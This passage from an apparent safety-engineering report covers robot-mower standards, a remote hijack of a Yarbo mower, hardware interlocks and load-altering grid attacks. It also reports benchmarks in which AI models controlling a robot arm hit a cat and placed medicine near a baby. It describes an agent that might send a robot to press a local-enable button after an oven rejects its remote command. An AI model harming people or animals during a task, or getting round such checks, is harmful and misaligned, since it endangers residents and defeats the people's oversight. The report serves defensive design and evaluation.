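Robot mowers and household robots move around, so people can't keep away from them as easily as from an oven. A mower carries its blades across the garden, possibly towards a child, and a robot with arms can carry a knife or a hot pan from room to room. Designers therefore have to limit how these machines move as well as how much heat or power they use.

### Blades, bumpers and the stop button

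IEC 60335-2-107 is the part of the appliance standard that covers robot mowers. CENELEC's *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2021) largely aligns the European version with it.

If someone lifts or tilts the mower, the blades must stop within two seconds. This protects a person who picks the mower up, but it is too slow for a hand that slides under the edge. If a blade disc turns 2,300 times a minute and slows steadily, it makes almost 40 more turns in those two seconds. The housing therefore has to keep hands and feet away from the blades. Laboratories test this by pushing a dummy foot towards the blades from all around the mower, with up to 20 N of force. IEC added a test simulating a standing child's foot in 2017, and the 2020 version also includes one for a kneeling child's foot.

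According to BSI's *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2015), the UK committee voted against an earlier European version because it considered the 60° angle at which the lift sensor operates too large.

When the mower bumps into something, its drive must stop before the blades can reach the object. The time allowed is the distance from the mower's front edge to the blades, divided by the mower's speed. If that distance is 15 cm and the mower is moving at half a metre a second, the drive has 0.3 seconds to stop. The mower must then move off in another direction, and if the collision sensor is still active after three seconds, the blades must stop.

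A collision must not deliver more than 5 joules. A 12 kg mower reaches that energy at about 0.9 metres per second, and a 91 kg machine at 0.33 metres per second. The mower must not push with more than 260 N for the first half second, or more than 130 N after that.

A stop button on top of the mower must override all other controls and stop every moving part. To restart the mower, a user has to enter a code of at least four characters, carry out two separate actions, or press several keys in response to prompts. The clause doesn't require any of these steps to take place at the mower, so an agent with the owner's app might be able to complete them unless another clause prevents it.

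The mower must also have a disabling device. If the device is a removable part, the mower cannot run without it. The battery can serve as this part if each pack weighs 5 kg or less and comes out without tools. Removing the battery works as a hard interlock because no command can put it back.

The other protections may depend on software. The standard requires that software to handle the less demanding of the two sets of faults described earlier. Both sets cover failures but not attacks. IEC's 2020 version also builds on the 2010 edition of the general standard, which predates Annex U and its rules on network access.

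### Children's feet and hedgehogs

In 2018 the German consumer organisation Stiftung Warentest tested eight robot mowers with dummy feet and fingers. All eight recognised a standing child as an obstacle, but two rode over the feet of a crawling child (The Star, 2018). Four years later the organisation was still criticising mowers' safety for children and small animals (Jungfer, 2022, *Robot lawnmowers flunk test by consumer organisation «Stiftung Warentest»*). Three of the models would have earned a "good" for mowing alone. These tests show that some mowers on sale could injure a child, but they don't measure how often this happens.

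Hedgehogs are small and mostly active at dusk and night. A 2026 paper from the German Bundestag describes a test in which five robot mower models did not reliably avoid them. Newer models do much better, especially those that combine cameras with laser sensors, but Germany has no standard test that buyers can rely on. Animal welfare groups want a nationwide ban on mowing at night, and more than 160,000 people had signed a petition for one by February 2026.

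An agent might choose to mow at night because nobody is using the lawn. A light sensor could prevent this by disconnecting the blade motor in the dark, without involving the main program. If dirt covered the sensor, the mower would just stop cutting.

### The Yarbo takeover

In May 2026 the security researcher Andreas Makris, in Germany, took control of a 91 kg Yarbo robot mower in the United States and drove it onto the journalist Sean Hollister, who had agreed to lie in its path. The blades were off and the robot was in reverse, so its tracks reached him first (Hollister, 2026, *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower*). It pinned him to the ground until Makris drove it off him. Futurism's *Hacker Takes Over Robot Lawnmower, Runs Over Innocent Man* reports that Hollister was unharmed.

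Makris was driving the robot with an on-screen joystick. CENELEC's limits on collision energy and force apply in automatic mode, when nobody is using a manual controller. A person steering a mower by hand can normally see what is in front of it, but a remote attacker may see only a camera picture, or may want to hit someone.

All the robots had the same root password, which gives full control of the onboard computer. The phone app also contained the same login details for every user. An attacker with these details needed only a robot's serial number to send it commands, according to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-10557*, which rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10. Makris was tracking more than 11,000 robots.

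The most important finding for a hard interlock is that, according to Makris, an attacker could send another command to turn the robot back on after someone pressed the emergency stop. A person standing next to the mower would then have no dependable way to stop it.

Yarbo accepted that the core technical findings were accurate. It disabled the remote diagnostic connections, reset the root passwords and promised separate credentials for each robot, which were still in development at the time of a later progress report. These changes make the robots harder to break into, but the company's first statement lists no change to the stop button. A button that latches down and cuts power to the motors until somebody twists it free would stop the robot even if an attacker had the root password.

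Mammotion, another mower maker, has had the same problem as Yarbo. In September 2026, researchers disclosed 14 flaws in its services. Some let an attacker control a mower remotely, and about 337,000 accounts were exposed, according to *Des tondeuses Mammotion pouvaient être piratées à distance* (Olivier, 2026).

### Limits for robots with arms

ISO 13482 is the international safety standard for robots that help people outside factories and hospitals. Its 2014 edition, which covers personal care robots, calls for limits on speed and contact force where the manufacturer's risk assessment shows a need for them, but it doesn't set one maximum for all robots. It also covers protective stops, in which the robot halts by itself, for instance when somebody comes too close.

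ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, the final draft of a replacement, was in the approval phase in June 2026. It extends the scope to commercial service robots and adds information on functional safety. BSI says the market has split into many types of robot since 2014, each with its own hazards.

A single force limit would be hard to choose, because some parts of the body are more easily hurt than others. CENELEC refers mower manufacturers to ISO/TS 15066, a specification for industrial robots that work beside people. The specification allows 130 N of sustained force on the lower leg but only 65 N on the face. A force acceptable from a mower's bumper could therefore be too high for a robot arm that reaches over a sofa.

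Stopping a robot can also be dangerous. A two-legged robot that loses power may fall on someone, and an arm that goes limp may drop a pan of hot oil. Spring-loaded brakes can hold the joints in place when the power fails, but they could also hold the arm against a person it has trapped. The robot may need to stop moving, keep its grip and let people push the arm away.

As of early December 2026, makers of home humanoids had published little about which limits on their robots no command can change. 1X introduced its NEO in October 2025 with a soft covering and tendon-driven joints, which should make collisions gentler whatever the software does. A limit set in the robot's main computer is weaker protection, because an attacker could take over that computer. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes how a researcher took full control of Unitree's G1 humanoid from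 Bluetooth range, without a password. A speed limit should therefore be set in a separate motor controller that the main computer cannot update.

### What the robot is holding

Force and speed limits are based on the assumption that the robot itself does the damage. If an empty hand presses on someone with 50 N over 50 cm², the pressure is 1 N/cm². If the same hand presses with the same force through a knife tip of 0.1 mm², the pressure is 50,000 N/cm², but the force sensor in the wrist gives the same reading.

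A robot can cause harm while staying within every speed and force limit, for example by setting a towel on a hot hob or putting a bottle of tablets within a toddler's reach. Preventing such harm requires recognising the object, the place and the danger, which a simple protective circuit cannot do.

The best place for a limit may therefore be outside the robot. The hob with a temperature-limiting sensor, described earlier, did not ignite anything at its medium setting, regardless of who had put the items there. A locked cabinet keeps tablets away from a robot as well as a child. The robot's build can also limit what it does. A robot whose hand reaches only 60 cm above the floor can pick up socks and toys but cannot put anything on a 90 cm worktop. However, it also couldn't cook or load a high shelf, and many buyers will want a robot that can.

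### LBJ-Bench

Two benchmarks from November 2026 tested how well current AI models judge such dangers. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on LBJ-Bench, a set of simulated tabletop scenes for a robot arm. The researchers drew 57 candidate hazards from a UK housing safety system, an international guide to child safety and home-insurance surveys, then reduced them to 17. They built 91 dangerous scenes in which the only safe response is not to do the task. Another 12 scenes call for similar actions with nothing at risk, to identify models that refuse everything.

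Twelve general-purpose models controlled the arm by using camera images to choose movements such as "pick" and "place". The researchers also asked each model whether the same instruction was risky, without giving it control of the arm. The table shows eight of the twelve models.

| Model | Called the instruction risky | Refused when in control | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88% | 72% | 24% |
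| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93% | 72% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 59% | 31% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 57% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78% | 11% | 54% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 96% | 13% | 63% |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 7% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 91% | 8% | 70% |

The remaining runs ended without a safety refusal or harm, usually because the robot failed at the task. Three of the four models not shown caused little harm, mainly because they failed most tasks.

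When asked about closing a microwave door with a cat in its path, GPT-6 Astra called the action risky. But when it controlled a robot arm, it planned to keep clear of the cat and hit the cat anyway.

The models did worst when the instruction sounded ordinary, such as "turn on the stove", and only the picture showed the danger. They caused harm in about half of these runs, compared with a quarter when the instruction revealed the danger. Poisoning was the hardest category, with harm in 61% of runs, because putting a closed medicine bottle near a baby looks harmless. Claude Fable 5.2 put medicine next to a baby while "staying clear of the baby", which guarded against a collision but not poisoning.

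In 49% of the harmful runs, the model's written comments mentioned neither the victim nor the hazard. The models wrote these comments after choosing their actions, so the omission doesn't prove that they failed to detect either. A reminder that the people and animals were living beings reduced harm from 37% to 30%, which helped but left most of the harm in place.

The researchers also tested eight models that were trained specifically to move robot arms and that output movements directly. These models almost never refrained from harmful tasks, and caused little harm only because they were bad at the tasks. Extra training on safe demonstrations made one of them, π0.5, more skilled, and as a result it caused harm in 35% of runs, up from 19%.

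The simulator has no heat, fire or breakage, so "harm" means the robot reached a dangerous arrangement, such as a tissue box on a lit burner. The models also ran at a low reasoning setting if they had one. The exact percentages may therefore differ in a real kitchen, but even the best models caused harm in about a quarter of the dangerous scenes, which is far too often for a final safeguard.

### HomeLoop

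*HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put a simulated robot in a house with networked devices and let hazards develop while it acted. A smoke alarm might mean an overheating pan, a pan on fire, a resident cooking or a faulty sensor. The robot could look through cameras, go to the kitchen, turn off the stove remotely or call the emergency services. Six models each attempted 20 tasks twice. The score weights five task families equally, including hazards and chores.

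| Model | Score | Runs with a forbidden action | Runs with a missed intervention | Intervened in harmless or false hazard alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 61.9% | 8 | 2 | 8 of 8 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | 51.4% | 6 | 3 | 6 of 8 |
| Sonnet 5 | 51.2% | 5 | 1 | 5 of 8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 42.9% | 0 | 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Luna 6 | 39.0% | 11 | 0 | 8 of 8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.0% | 12 | 2 | 6 of 8 |

Astra, Gemini and Luna usually shut off the stove or the water within one simulated second of the alarm. They sent 39 of 40 shutoff commands before looking at any image, although in the overheating-pan task they had 170 seconds before the oil caught fire. Gemma waited longer but made only one of 20 required emergency calls and never shut off the water during a real leak.

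A ruined dinner and a kitchen fire count the same in the score because either one fails the task. For safety, turning off a stove too readily is a far less serious error than missing a fire or making a needless emergency call.

Results in one house were also a poor guide to results in others. In ten more homes, Gemma completed 42% of the tasks tested, compared with 60% for the same mix of tasks in the original house. It never interrupted a resident's cooking in the main test, but did so in seven of the eight new homes where the researchers tried that task.

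The simulation paused while the models computed their responses. In real time, their median delay before intervening ranged from 5 to 89 seconds. A mower moving at half a metre a second travels 2.5 metres in five seconds, so collision protection has to work without waiting for a language model.

### When a robot presses the button

Local enabling on an oven relies on a person in the kitchen to press its button. But a robot hand can also press it, and so can a motorised button presser, a small device that sticks beside a switch and pushes it on command. Button pressers usually cost less than $50, and an owner might fit one to an oven for convenience. An agent told to have dinner ready by seven might send a robot to press the button when the oven rejects its remote command.

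| Control | What a press is supposed to show | What a machine could do |
|---|---|---|
| Oven's remote-enable button | someone has looked inside | enable the oven with a plastic tray in it |
| Heater's cut-out reset | someone has found the fault | reset the cut-out after every trip |
| Boiler's reset button | someone has checked the boiler | keep restarting a boiler that won't light |
| Garage door's constant-pressure control | someone is watching the door | hold the button until the door is shut |
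| Switch that permits remote unlocking | a resident wants it on | turn it on while everyone is asleep |

If a house has such a machine, a network command can make it press these buttons, so they are no longer hard interlocks. The thermal cut-out, the relief valve and the boiler's flame supervision remain hard interlocks because they respond to heat, pressure or a flame rather than to a person's decision.

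With presence sensing, the oven could accept a button press only when it detects someone nearby. A radar sensor can pick up the small movements of breathing, which a robot doesn't make. But a person asleep on the kitchen sofa would also trigger the sensor, and a dog might too. Detecting someone nearby doesn't establish that they pressed the button or looked in the oven.

A fingerprint reader on the oven's button makes it more likely that a person pressed it. It stops an ordinary button-pressing device, but guests can't use the oven until somebody enrols them, and the reader often fails on wet or floury fingers.

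**A key the robot does not hold** is simpler. The oven could require a removable key or a tag on a resident's wristband. The key fails if people leave it in the oven, as many will. Putting it in a drawer may not help either, since HomeLoop's tasks include finding and fetching a resident's glasses, and a robot that can do that can probably find a key. A wrist tag is safer if its range is a few centimetres and the resident doesn't take it off to cook.

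Robot makers could also program their machines not to press marked buttons. A protected chip in the hand could read a tag beside the button and disable the fingers, even if an attacker controlled the main computer. But every robot maker would have to support the same tag, and the tag wouldn't stop a $50 button presser.

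## Which actions need a limit no controller can change

Putting a fixed limit on every household device action would be expensive, sometimes stop devices that were working properly, and prevent uses that owners reasonably want. The differences among the devices described so far suggest five questions for deciding which actions need a fixed limit.

### Five questions

Whether an action needs a fixed limit depends partly on how severe the harm could be and whether anyone can undo it. An agent that sends water at 60 °C to a bath can scar a child for life, whereas one that keeps a refrigerator at 8 °C makes the milk sour early. A household can replace spoiled food, so such losses rarely justify adding a hardware interlock to every device.

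**Does the harm come faster than a person can step in?** In the earlier examples, a mower had 0.3 seconds to stop before its blades reached an obstacle, a pan of oil took about six minutes to ignite, and a freezer took 40 hours to thaw with its cooling off. An owner who needs 45 minutes to get home can save the food but will be too late to prevent a kitchen fire. A remote "off" command is quicker, but it may not work if an attacker controls the device.

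**Can the device sense whether it is within a safe limit?** A cut-out responds to heat, a burner control detects its flame, and a garage door's beam detects a leg, but an ordinary oven has no sensor for a plastic tray. The law can require a device to prevent dangers it cannot sense. The UK government's draft *Energy Smart Appliances Regulations 2026* would require car chargers, home batteries and some electric heating to "override signal or user input" that would put people or property at risk. This is close to requiring an interlock, because it covers commands from any sender. A home battery can comply when the danger is a hot cell, because it measures cell temperature, but a storage heater may be unable to detect a curtain draped over it. The draft also lets manufacturers comply through configuration, so the limit could be in firmware that a remote update can replace. According to the UK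 government's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2025), consultation on the draft closed in February 2026, and ministers expected to lay the regulations before Parliament in the second quarter of that year.

A manufacturer can set a limit tightly if a false stop does little harm, such as when an oven shuts off and delays dinner. If a false stop could do serious harm, the device needs a looser limit or a safe state other than "off". For example, a boiler that shuts off in January may let the pipes freeze, and a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on someone.

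A fixed limit suits physical hazards such as water at 60 °C, which burns people no matter who asked for it. It is less suited to questions of authority, such as whether to open the front door, because the answer depends on who is outside.

The answers lead to one of four placings:

1. If the harm is minor or easy to reverse, the agent can act freely.
2. If it is serious and depends on who is asking, a person should confirm each action outside the agent's channel. The request should appear on something the agent cannot operate, name the device and the action, and expire after a few minutes.
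3. If it is serious and physical, and the device can sense the safe limit, that limit belongs in hardware or an isolated protective chip.
4. If it is serious and physical but the device cannot sense the danger, somebody has to look. The device should require local enabling, and firmware should limit how long the permission lasts and what it covers.

The limit an action needs can also depend on how quickly harm develops and how much trouble a false stop causes. *Legionella* can kill, and a water heater can sense its own temperature, which would normally call for a hardware limit, but the bacteria grow slowly enough for the firmware rule suggested earlier. If false stops would cause serious problems, the limit should usually do something different when it acts. A freezer's limit, for example, should start the compressor rather than stop it.

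### The order of measures in Guide 51

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, is a guide for committees on addressing safety in the standards they write. It defines risk as a combination of the severity and probability of harm. The probability depends on people's exposure to the hazard, the chance of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. The questions about severity and speed follow from this definition, because fast harm is hard to avoid. The question about false stops reflects another clause, under which a measure against one risk should not create another intolerable risk.

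Guide 51 has no real counterpart to the question about authority. It asks designers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which it defines as use that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. A command that a stranger has planted in a calendar invitation fits this definition poorly. But connecting an agent to an oven is predictable human behaviour, so a committee could reasonably treat the agent's mistakes as foreseeable misuse.

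The guide ranks protective measures in a fixed order:

1. **Inherently safe design** removes the hazard or reduces the risk by changing the product itself, as when a heated towel rail has an element too weak to overheat.
2. **Guards and protective devices**, such as cut-outs and light beams, come next where design cannot reasonably do enough.
3. **Information for users** comes last, and may not replace design or guards.

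ISO/IEC chose this order because protection inherent in the product is likely to keep working, while even well-designed guards "can fail or be violated" and users may not follow instructions.

An agent's instructions count as information for users. "Never heat the oven above 220 °C without asking" works like a line in a manual, except that its reader is a language model, which, like a person, may not follow it. Under the guide's order of priority, a manufacturer shouldn't offer such an instruction in place of a cut-out. UL 858's 2017 revision fits poorly with that order because it allowed a warning in the manual to replace a rule that opening the oven door cancelled remote mode.

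Local enabling is harder to rank because the button is a protective device, but how well it protects depends on the person who presses it. BSI's *Guidelines for safety-related risk assessment and risk reduction for collaborative safety system*, a supplement to Guide 51, covers protection that people, machines and their surroundings provide together. A cook who looks into an oven before pressing its remote button reasonably fits that description.

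### Twenty-three actions

The table applies the five questions to common household actions. The last column marks placings that a reasonable designer might dispute.

| Placing | Action | Main reason | Disputable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed hardware limit | Heat an oven or heater beyond what its casing withstands | A cut-out senses the heat, and a false trip costs little | no |
| Fixed hardware limit | Start a hob | Oil can ignite in minutes, and somebody has to put the pan there anyway | yes |
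| Fixed hardware limit | Send scalding water to a tap | Burns take seconds, and a mixing valve responds to the water itself | no |
| Fixed hardware limit | Hold a gas valve open without a flame | Gas can explode, and the burner control detects the flame | no |
| Fixed hardware limit | Overheat a freezer's evaporator or keep its cooling off for hours | Sensors inside can detect both | no |
| Fixed hardware limit | Let an occupied house cool below 5 °C | Pipes burst, and a frost thermostat is cheap | no |
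| Fixed hardware limit | Keep closing a garage door on a person | Crushing is fast, and the door can detect an obstruction | no |
| Fixed hardware limit | Run a mower's blades after someone lifts it or presses stop | Injury is immediate and may be permanent | no |
| Fixed hardware limit | Stop someone leaving through a locked door | A fire leaves no time to argue with a lock | no |
| Fixed hardware limit | Charge a home battery beyond its cells' limits | Switching off may not stop a battery fire | yes |
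| Fixed hardware limit | Draw more current than a car charger's wiring can carry | The wiring can overheat out of sight, and a breaker senses the current | no |
| Firmware limit with local enabling | Start an oven | The oven cannot tell what is inside | yes |
| Firmware limit with local enabling | Start a portable heater | The heater cannot tell what is in front of it | no |
| Firmware limit with local enabling | Start a robot mower | Some mowers still fail to detect a crawling child | yes |
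| Firmware limit with local enabling | Reset a boiler lockout | Somebody may need to find the fault | yes |
| Firmware limit with local enabling | Silence a smoke alarm | A real fire kills quickly, but false alarms are common | yes |
| Confirmation outside the agent's channel | Unlock a door, open a garage or turn off a burglar alarm | The harm depends on who is outside | no |
| Confirmation outside the agent's channel | Create a door code or an automation that unlocks | It gives permission for later entries | no |
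| Confirmation outside the agent's channel | Use a home battery's emergency reserve | Somebody may depend on it in a power cut | yes |
| Free to the agent | Lock a door | People inside can still get out | yes |
| Free to the agent | Choose temperatures within the resident's limits | The worst result is discomfort or waste | no |
| Free to the agent | Schedule car charging | The charger limits its own current | yes |
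| Free to the agent | Switch off an oven or hob | The usual cost is an undercooked dinner | no |

**Smoke alarms.** Silencing a smoke alarm should require a person to press a button at the alarm, or on a wall if the ceiling is out of reach, and the quiet period should be short. An agent with a kitchen camera may see that the smoke comes from burnt toast, but it may be wrong, or somebody may be asleep in a room without a camera. Carbon monoxide alarms need a stricter rule. The gas has no colour or smell, so neither an agent nor an owner can tell from a picture that the alarm is false, and no remote command should silence it.

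The case for allowing the one or two remote boiler resets suggested earlier is stronger. Requiring someone to press the reset button after the first failure would lower the risk of explosion but make frozen pipes more likely.

Owners buy **robot mowers** so that they don't have to start them, and having to press a button before every cut defeats that purpose. The button press may not be needed in a fenced garden without children. The mowers' classification should change once they reliably pass tests with dummies of crawling children.

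With a **home battery**, the dispute is over who may change the limit. An overcharged lithium-ion cell can enter thermal runaway, in which its reactions produce heat faster than the cell can release it, and this may set off neighboring cells. Disconnecting the charger then does little good, so a protective circuit must disconnect the battery before any cell's temperature or voltage gets too high. But a manufacturer that discovers a defect in its cells will want to lower the maximum charge in every house at once. As with the oven limit proposed earlier, updates should be able to lower the maximum but never raise it.

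An agent can earn money by selling a home battery's stored electricity in the early evening, when prices are high, but this leaves less for a power cut. If someone in the house uses an oxygen concentrator that draws 300 W, a full 10 kWh battery can run it for about 33 hours, but a battery at 10% can run it for only about three. The resident should therefore set the reserve on the battery itself, where the agent can't change it. The agent could manage the reserve freely in a house where a power cut would only be an inconvenience.

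The table leaves the controller free to lock a door because the inside handle always works, but an agent could still lock a child out in the snow. A keypad that works without the internet would let a child who knows the code back in. Whether car charging needs a limit is open to dispute because many chargers could start at once.

### Remote oven start in full

The severity of an accidental oven start is high but uncertain. Most accidental starts waste electricity or burn food, but a few may start a fire. The harm can develop within minutes, and remote starting is meant for times when nobody is in the kitchen. Wrongly refusing a remote start delays a meal.

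A fixed hardware limit alone won't do, because an oven at 200 °C may be roasting a chicken or melting a plastic tray.

A confirmation on the owner's phone would not help much either. An owner on a train is entitled to start the oven but can't see what is in it, and may tap "yes" from memory. That leaves requiring someone at the oven to enable remote starting, with the permission lapsing when the door opens.

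Suppose, using invented numbers, that a household starts its oven remotely 50 times a year, that 1 start in 500 finds something unsuitable inside, and that 1 in 50 of those causes a fire. A million households would then have 2,000 fires a year. If looking inside prevents nine in ten of them, it prevents 1,800 fires. At five seconds a press, those households spend about 69,000 hours a year on the button, or 39 hours for each fire prevented, which is well worth it. If fires were a hundred times rarer, the figure would be 3,900 hours, roughly two years of full-time work, and the decision would be much closer. People also sometimes forget to press the button, and then they can't start the oven remotely that day.

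The accounts of June ovens and the recalls of ranges do not show how often such incidents happen, so classifying this action is a matter of judgement. An incident could destroy a house and perhaps kill someone, while enabling the appliance in person takes a few seconds. Requiring local enabling is therefore the better default until somebody has measured the risk.

Two changes to the oven could move the action into the free group. One is a camera that recognises a tray or a box, but it would have to work reliably through a greasy window, and an attacker must not be able to replace its picture. A simpler change is a remote "keep warm" mode with its own weak heating element and a cut-out at about 90 °C. That temperature might soften some plastics but is far too low to ignite paper, so the mode would need no button.

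How long the permission lasts also matters. Twelve hours suits someone who loads a casserole before work, but raw chicken should not sit in a warm kitchen that long. An oven can't detect this danger, but the person who loads it can be expected to know about it.

### Many devices commanded together

A limit in one oven responds only to conditions in that oven. If a few hundred thousand ovens start in the same second, they may disturb the electricity supply even though each one is safe. The attacks on supermarket refrigeration showed that simultaneous commands are possible in practice, and such commands don't require an attacker. If a cheap tariff begins at 00:30, a million agents that read the same price may start a million chargers at that moment.

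An electricity grid has to match supply and demand constantly. When demand suddenly exceeds supply, the generators slow and the frequency falls below its normal value (50 Hz in Britain). Reserves then respond within seconds. If they are too small or too slow, automatic equipment disconnects some customers to keep power on for the rest.

*BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) used simulations to show how an attacker could exploit this through high-wattage home devices. In a small model of the western US grid, a sudden 30% rise in demand made every generator disconnect. Switching on 90,000 air conditioners at 1 kW each, or 18,000 water heaters at 5 kW each, was enough to cause that rise. Either adds 90 MW, so the whole model carried only about 300 MW, and the low device counts are a poor guide to how many an attacker would need on a national grid.

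Their simulation of Poland's grid at its 2008 summer peak is more worrying. An increase in demand of just 1%, equivalent to 210,000 air conditioners, overloaded some lines. As these failed, the power moved to other lines and overloaded them too, until 263 lines had failed and 86% of the load had lost power. Here the reserves could hold the frequency, but grid operators have little control over which lines carry the extra power in the first seconds.

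*Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (Maksud and Lakshminarayana, 2025) gives a threshold for Britain, using the grid operator's open model with total demand of about 40 GW. In that model, a sudden extra load of 1,027 MW lowered the frequency to 48.8 Hz, at which point automatic equipment disconnected 5% of demand, or about 2 GW. With 500 MW of fast-responding batteries, reaching that frequency took 1,541 MW. Dividing these loads by the power of one device gives the number of devices an attacker would need. The table uses Soltan and colleagues' appliance ratings and 7 kW for a home car charger.

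| Device | Power | Number for 1,027 MW | Number for 1,541 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car charger | 7 kW | 147,000 | 220,000 |
| Electric water heater | 5 kW | 205,000 | 308,000 |
| Electric oven | 4 kW | 257,000 | 385,000 |
| Space heater | 1.5 kW | 685,000 | 1,027,000 |

Britain has about 28 million households, so 257,000 ovens is fewer than one home in a hundred. These device counts are minimums, because a charger draws power only when a car is attached and a water heater only when its tank has cooled, but nearly all ovens are off and ready to heat at 3 am. Local enabling would protect the grid as well as the kitchen. If only one oven in 20 were enabled at a given moment, an attacker would need to control more than five million ovens.

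The threshold is approximate because the model is based on the operator's 2013 plans, and the grid has changed a good deal since. The threshold is higher for a larger grid. *Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure* (2026) cites an estimate that shifting the frequency by 1 Hz takes 2 to 3.5 times the grid's frequency containment reserve, the power that responds automatically to a disturbance. Continental Europe keeps about 3,000 MW in reserve, so an attacker would need 6,000 to 10,500 MW, or 860,000 to 1.5 million car chargers.

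### Britain's random delay

Britain already requires each home car charger to have a built-in limit that helps prevent many chargers from starting at once. Under the *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021*, a charger must wait for a random time of up to 600 seconds before it starts charging or changes its power. It picks a new delay each time, to the nearest second.

If 147,000 chargers received a start command together, about 245 would start each second, adding 1.7 MW a second instead of 1,029 MW at once. The full load would still arrive within ten minutes, but grid operators can bring more generation online in that time. Even a short spread helps. When Maksud and Lakshminarayana split the 1,541 MW into three steps over five seconds, the frequency took 85 seconds to fall to 48.8 Hz, instead of the 28 seconds it took after a single jump. They conclude that delays built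 into smart devices could significantly reduce the effect of such attacks.

The British delay is not a hard interlock, because the regulations require that a network command can lengthen or shorten the maximum delay, and the owner can cancel it. An attacker with enough control of the chargers might cancel the delay on all of them and then send the start command. The draft regulations would extend the delay to electric heating and home batteries, and a user's cancellation would apply only once. But "load controllers", the firms that send commands to many homes, could still adjust the delay's length remotely. Someone who broke into such a firm might therefore be able to remove the delay and start the devices.

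A manufacturer could keep the adjustable delay and add a fixed minimum in protected hardware, such as a random wait of up to 60 seconds after any remote command. That would limit the rise in demand from the 147,000 chargers to about 17 MW a second, and hardly anyone charging a car overnight would notice. A button on the charger could let someone standing beside it skip the wait. Each charger must generate its own random number, because chargers that all derived their delay from the same clock would start together. A sudden fall in demand also disturbs the grid, so a remote stop command could reduce the power gradually, but an electrical fault or pressing the button must stop charging at once.

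Some chargers are paid to respond to the grid within seconds, and the regulations exempt them from the delay while they do so. These chargers could have another limit based on grid frequency, which is nearly the same at every socket. A charger can measure the frequency and block any increase in its own load when it is below, say, 49.8 Hz. Frequency gives each charger some information about the combined effect of all the other devices, but it doesn't reveal an overloaded line.

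Protection for power lines has to come from outside the home. *Defending the power grid by segmenting the EV charging cyber infrastructure* (2026) proposes dividing the communication network so that one break-in reaches fewer chargers. It cites simulations in which segmentation reduced the worst-case disconnection of customers by up to half. The UK government is also planning licences for load controllers, with conditions meant to protect consumers and the electricity system, according to another consultation, *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme*. Grid operators can also prepare by adjusting their generators. In a 2019 follow-up, Soltan and colleagues found generator settings for a model of New England's grid that prevented line overloads when an attacker changed demand by up to 8%. The settings raised operating costs by up to 2% or 6%, depending on the method. Grid customers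 would pay that even if no attack came, whereas a delay in a charger costs almost nothing.

### Objections to fixed limits

People learn to defeat interlocks that trip for no reason. An owner whose heater keeps cutting out may bridge the cut-out with wire, which disables it. If 5% of owners did this in the earlier example, where cut-outs failed on 1% of demands, the average chance of failure would rise to about 6%. A less sensitive cut-out that failed on 2% of demands, but never annoyed anyone enough to bridge it, would fail about a third as often. The objection is a good reason to set limits well outside normal use and to give people a legitimate way to deal with nuisance trips, such as a smoke alarm's short quiet period. It is a weaker reason to move the limit into software, because one person can then defeat it in every home.

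Another drawback of a fixed limit is that nobody can correct it remotely, but manufacturers often stop updating devices long before the devices stop working. Most of the Danfoss controllers hit in the refrigeration attacks were out of support, and the flaw in Copeland's equipment was also in discontinued controllers, according to ABC News' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026). Their owners could no longer get remote corrections, but attackers could still change the settings. If the manufacturer adds an adjustable firmware limit inside the fixed one, it can correct most mistakes, and the fixed limit remains when support ends.

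Interlocks can fail, as the garage door deaths and the Nest Protect recall showed. A failed protection can be worse than none if people have come to rely on it. For example, some parents may let children play near a garage door because they have seen it reverse. More appliances could make failures visible by checking their own protections, as garage door openers do. An oven with a second cut-out relay could open that relay each time it starts and check that the current stops.

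Disabled people may lose most from a rule that somebody must press a button at the device. Remote operation may allow a person who can't reach the oven or get to the front door to live alone, and a protection that leaves them unable to cook creates a new problem. ISO/IEC includes people with disabilities among the users whose behaviour designers must consider.

The button doesn't have to be on the oven's front panel, however. Many people with limited movement already use a large button, a head switch or a tube they blow into. The oven could accept such a switch over its own short-range link, provided the agent can't operate the switch. A carer could also check the oven at noon and enable it for the evening. For the front door, a resident could leave remote unlocking on and confirm each visitor with the same switch.

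Some people will still be unable to use any of these. They should be able to choose a version with fewer physical steps and additional protections, such as a lower maximum temperature, a shorter running time and a smoke alarm that cuts the oven's power. The choice should be mainly the resident's, but not entirely, because a fire in a block of flats also endangers the neighbours.

The last objection is that a capable agent might judge better than a fixed rule. An agent with a camera can often recognise a towel on a hob, which a cut-out can't. In the robot tests described earlier, even the best models caused harm in about a quarter of the dangerous scenes, but models are improving quickly and that figure may fall. Suppose a future agent does judge better than the rule, and exceeding a limit saves the household £5 when the agent is right and costs £100,000 when it is wrong. The exception then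 saves money overall only if the agent is wrong less than once in 20,000 times. Those errors include every command sent by a hijacked agent or directly by an attacker, because the device receives the same command in each case.

By this calculation, fixed limits are better where exceeding them would gain little, as with the temperature of bath water or an oven's casing. The table leaves comfort, schedules and switching off to the agent because the gain there is large or the right answer depends on circumstances. An agent can also be stricter than the device, for instance by refusing to start an oven that is within every limit because the camera shows a pizza box inside. If good agents often have sound reasons to exceed a limit, the manufacturer has probably set it in the wrong place. The device should record the commands it refuses so that engineers can review them before setting the limit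 for the next model.

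## What an AI agent must still be trusted with

In a device with a hard interlock, an AI agent is part of the control function, like a thermostat, and each dangerous command it sends is a demand on the protection. The earlier formula, which gives a harm rate from a demand rate, also gives the number of dangerous commands an agent may send if we start from the harm people will tolerate.

### How often an agent may be wrong

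permitted demand rate = tolerable harm rate ÷ probability of failure on demand

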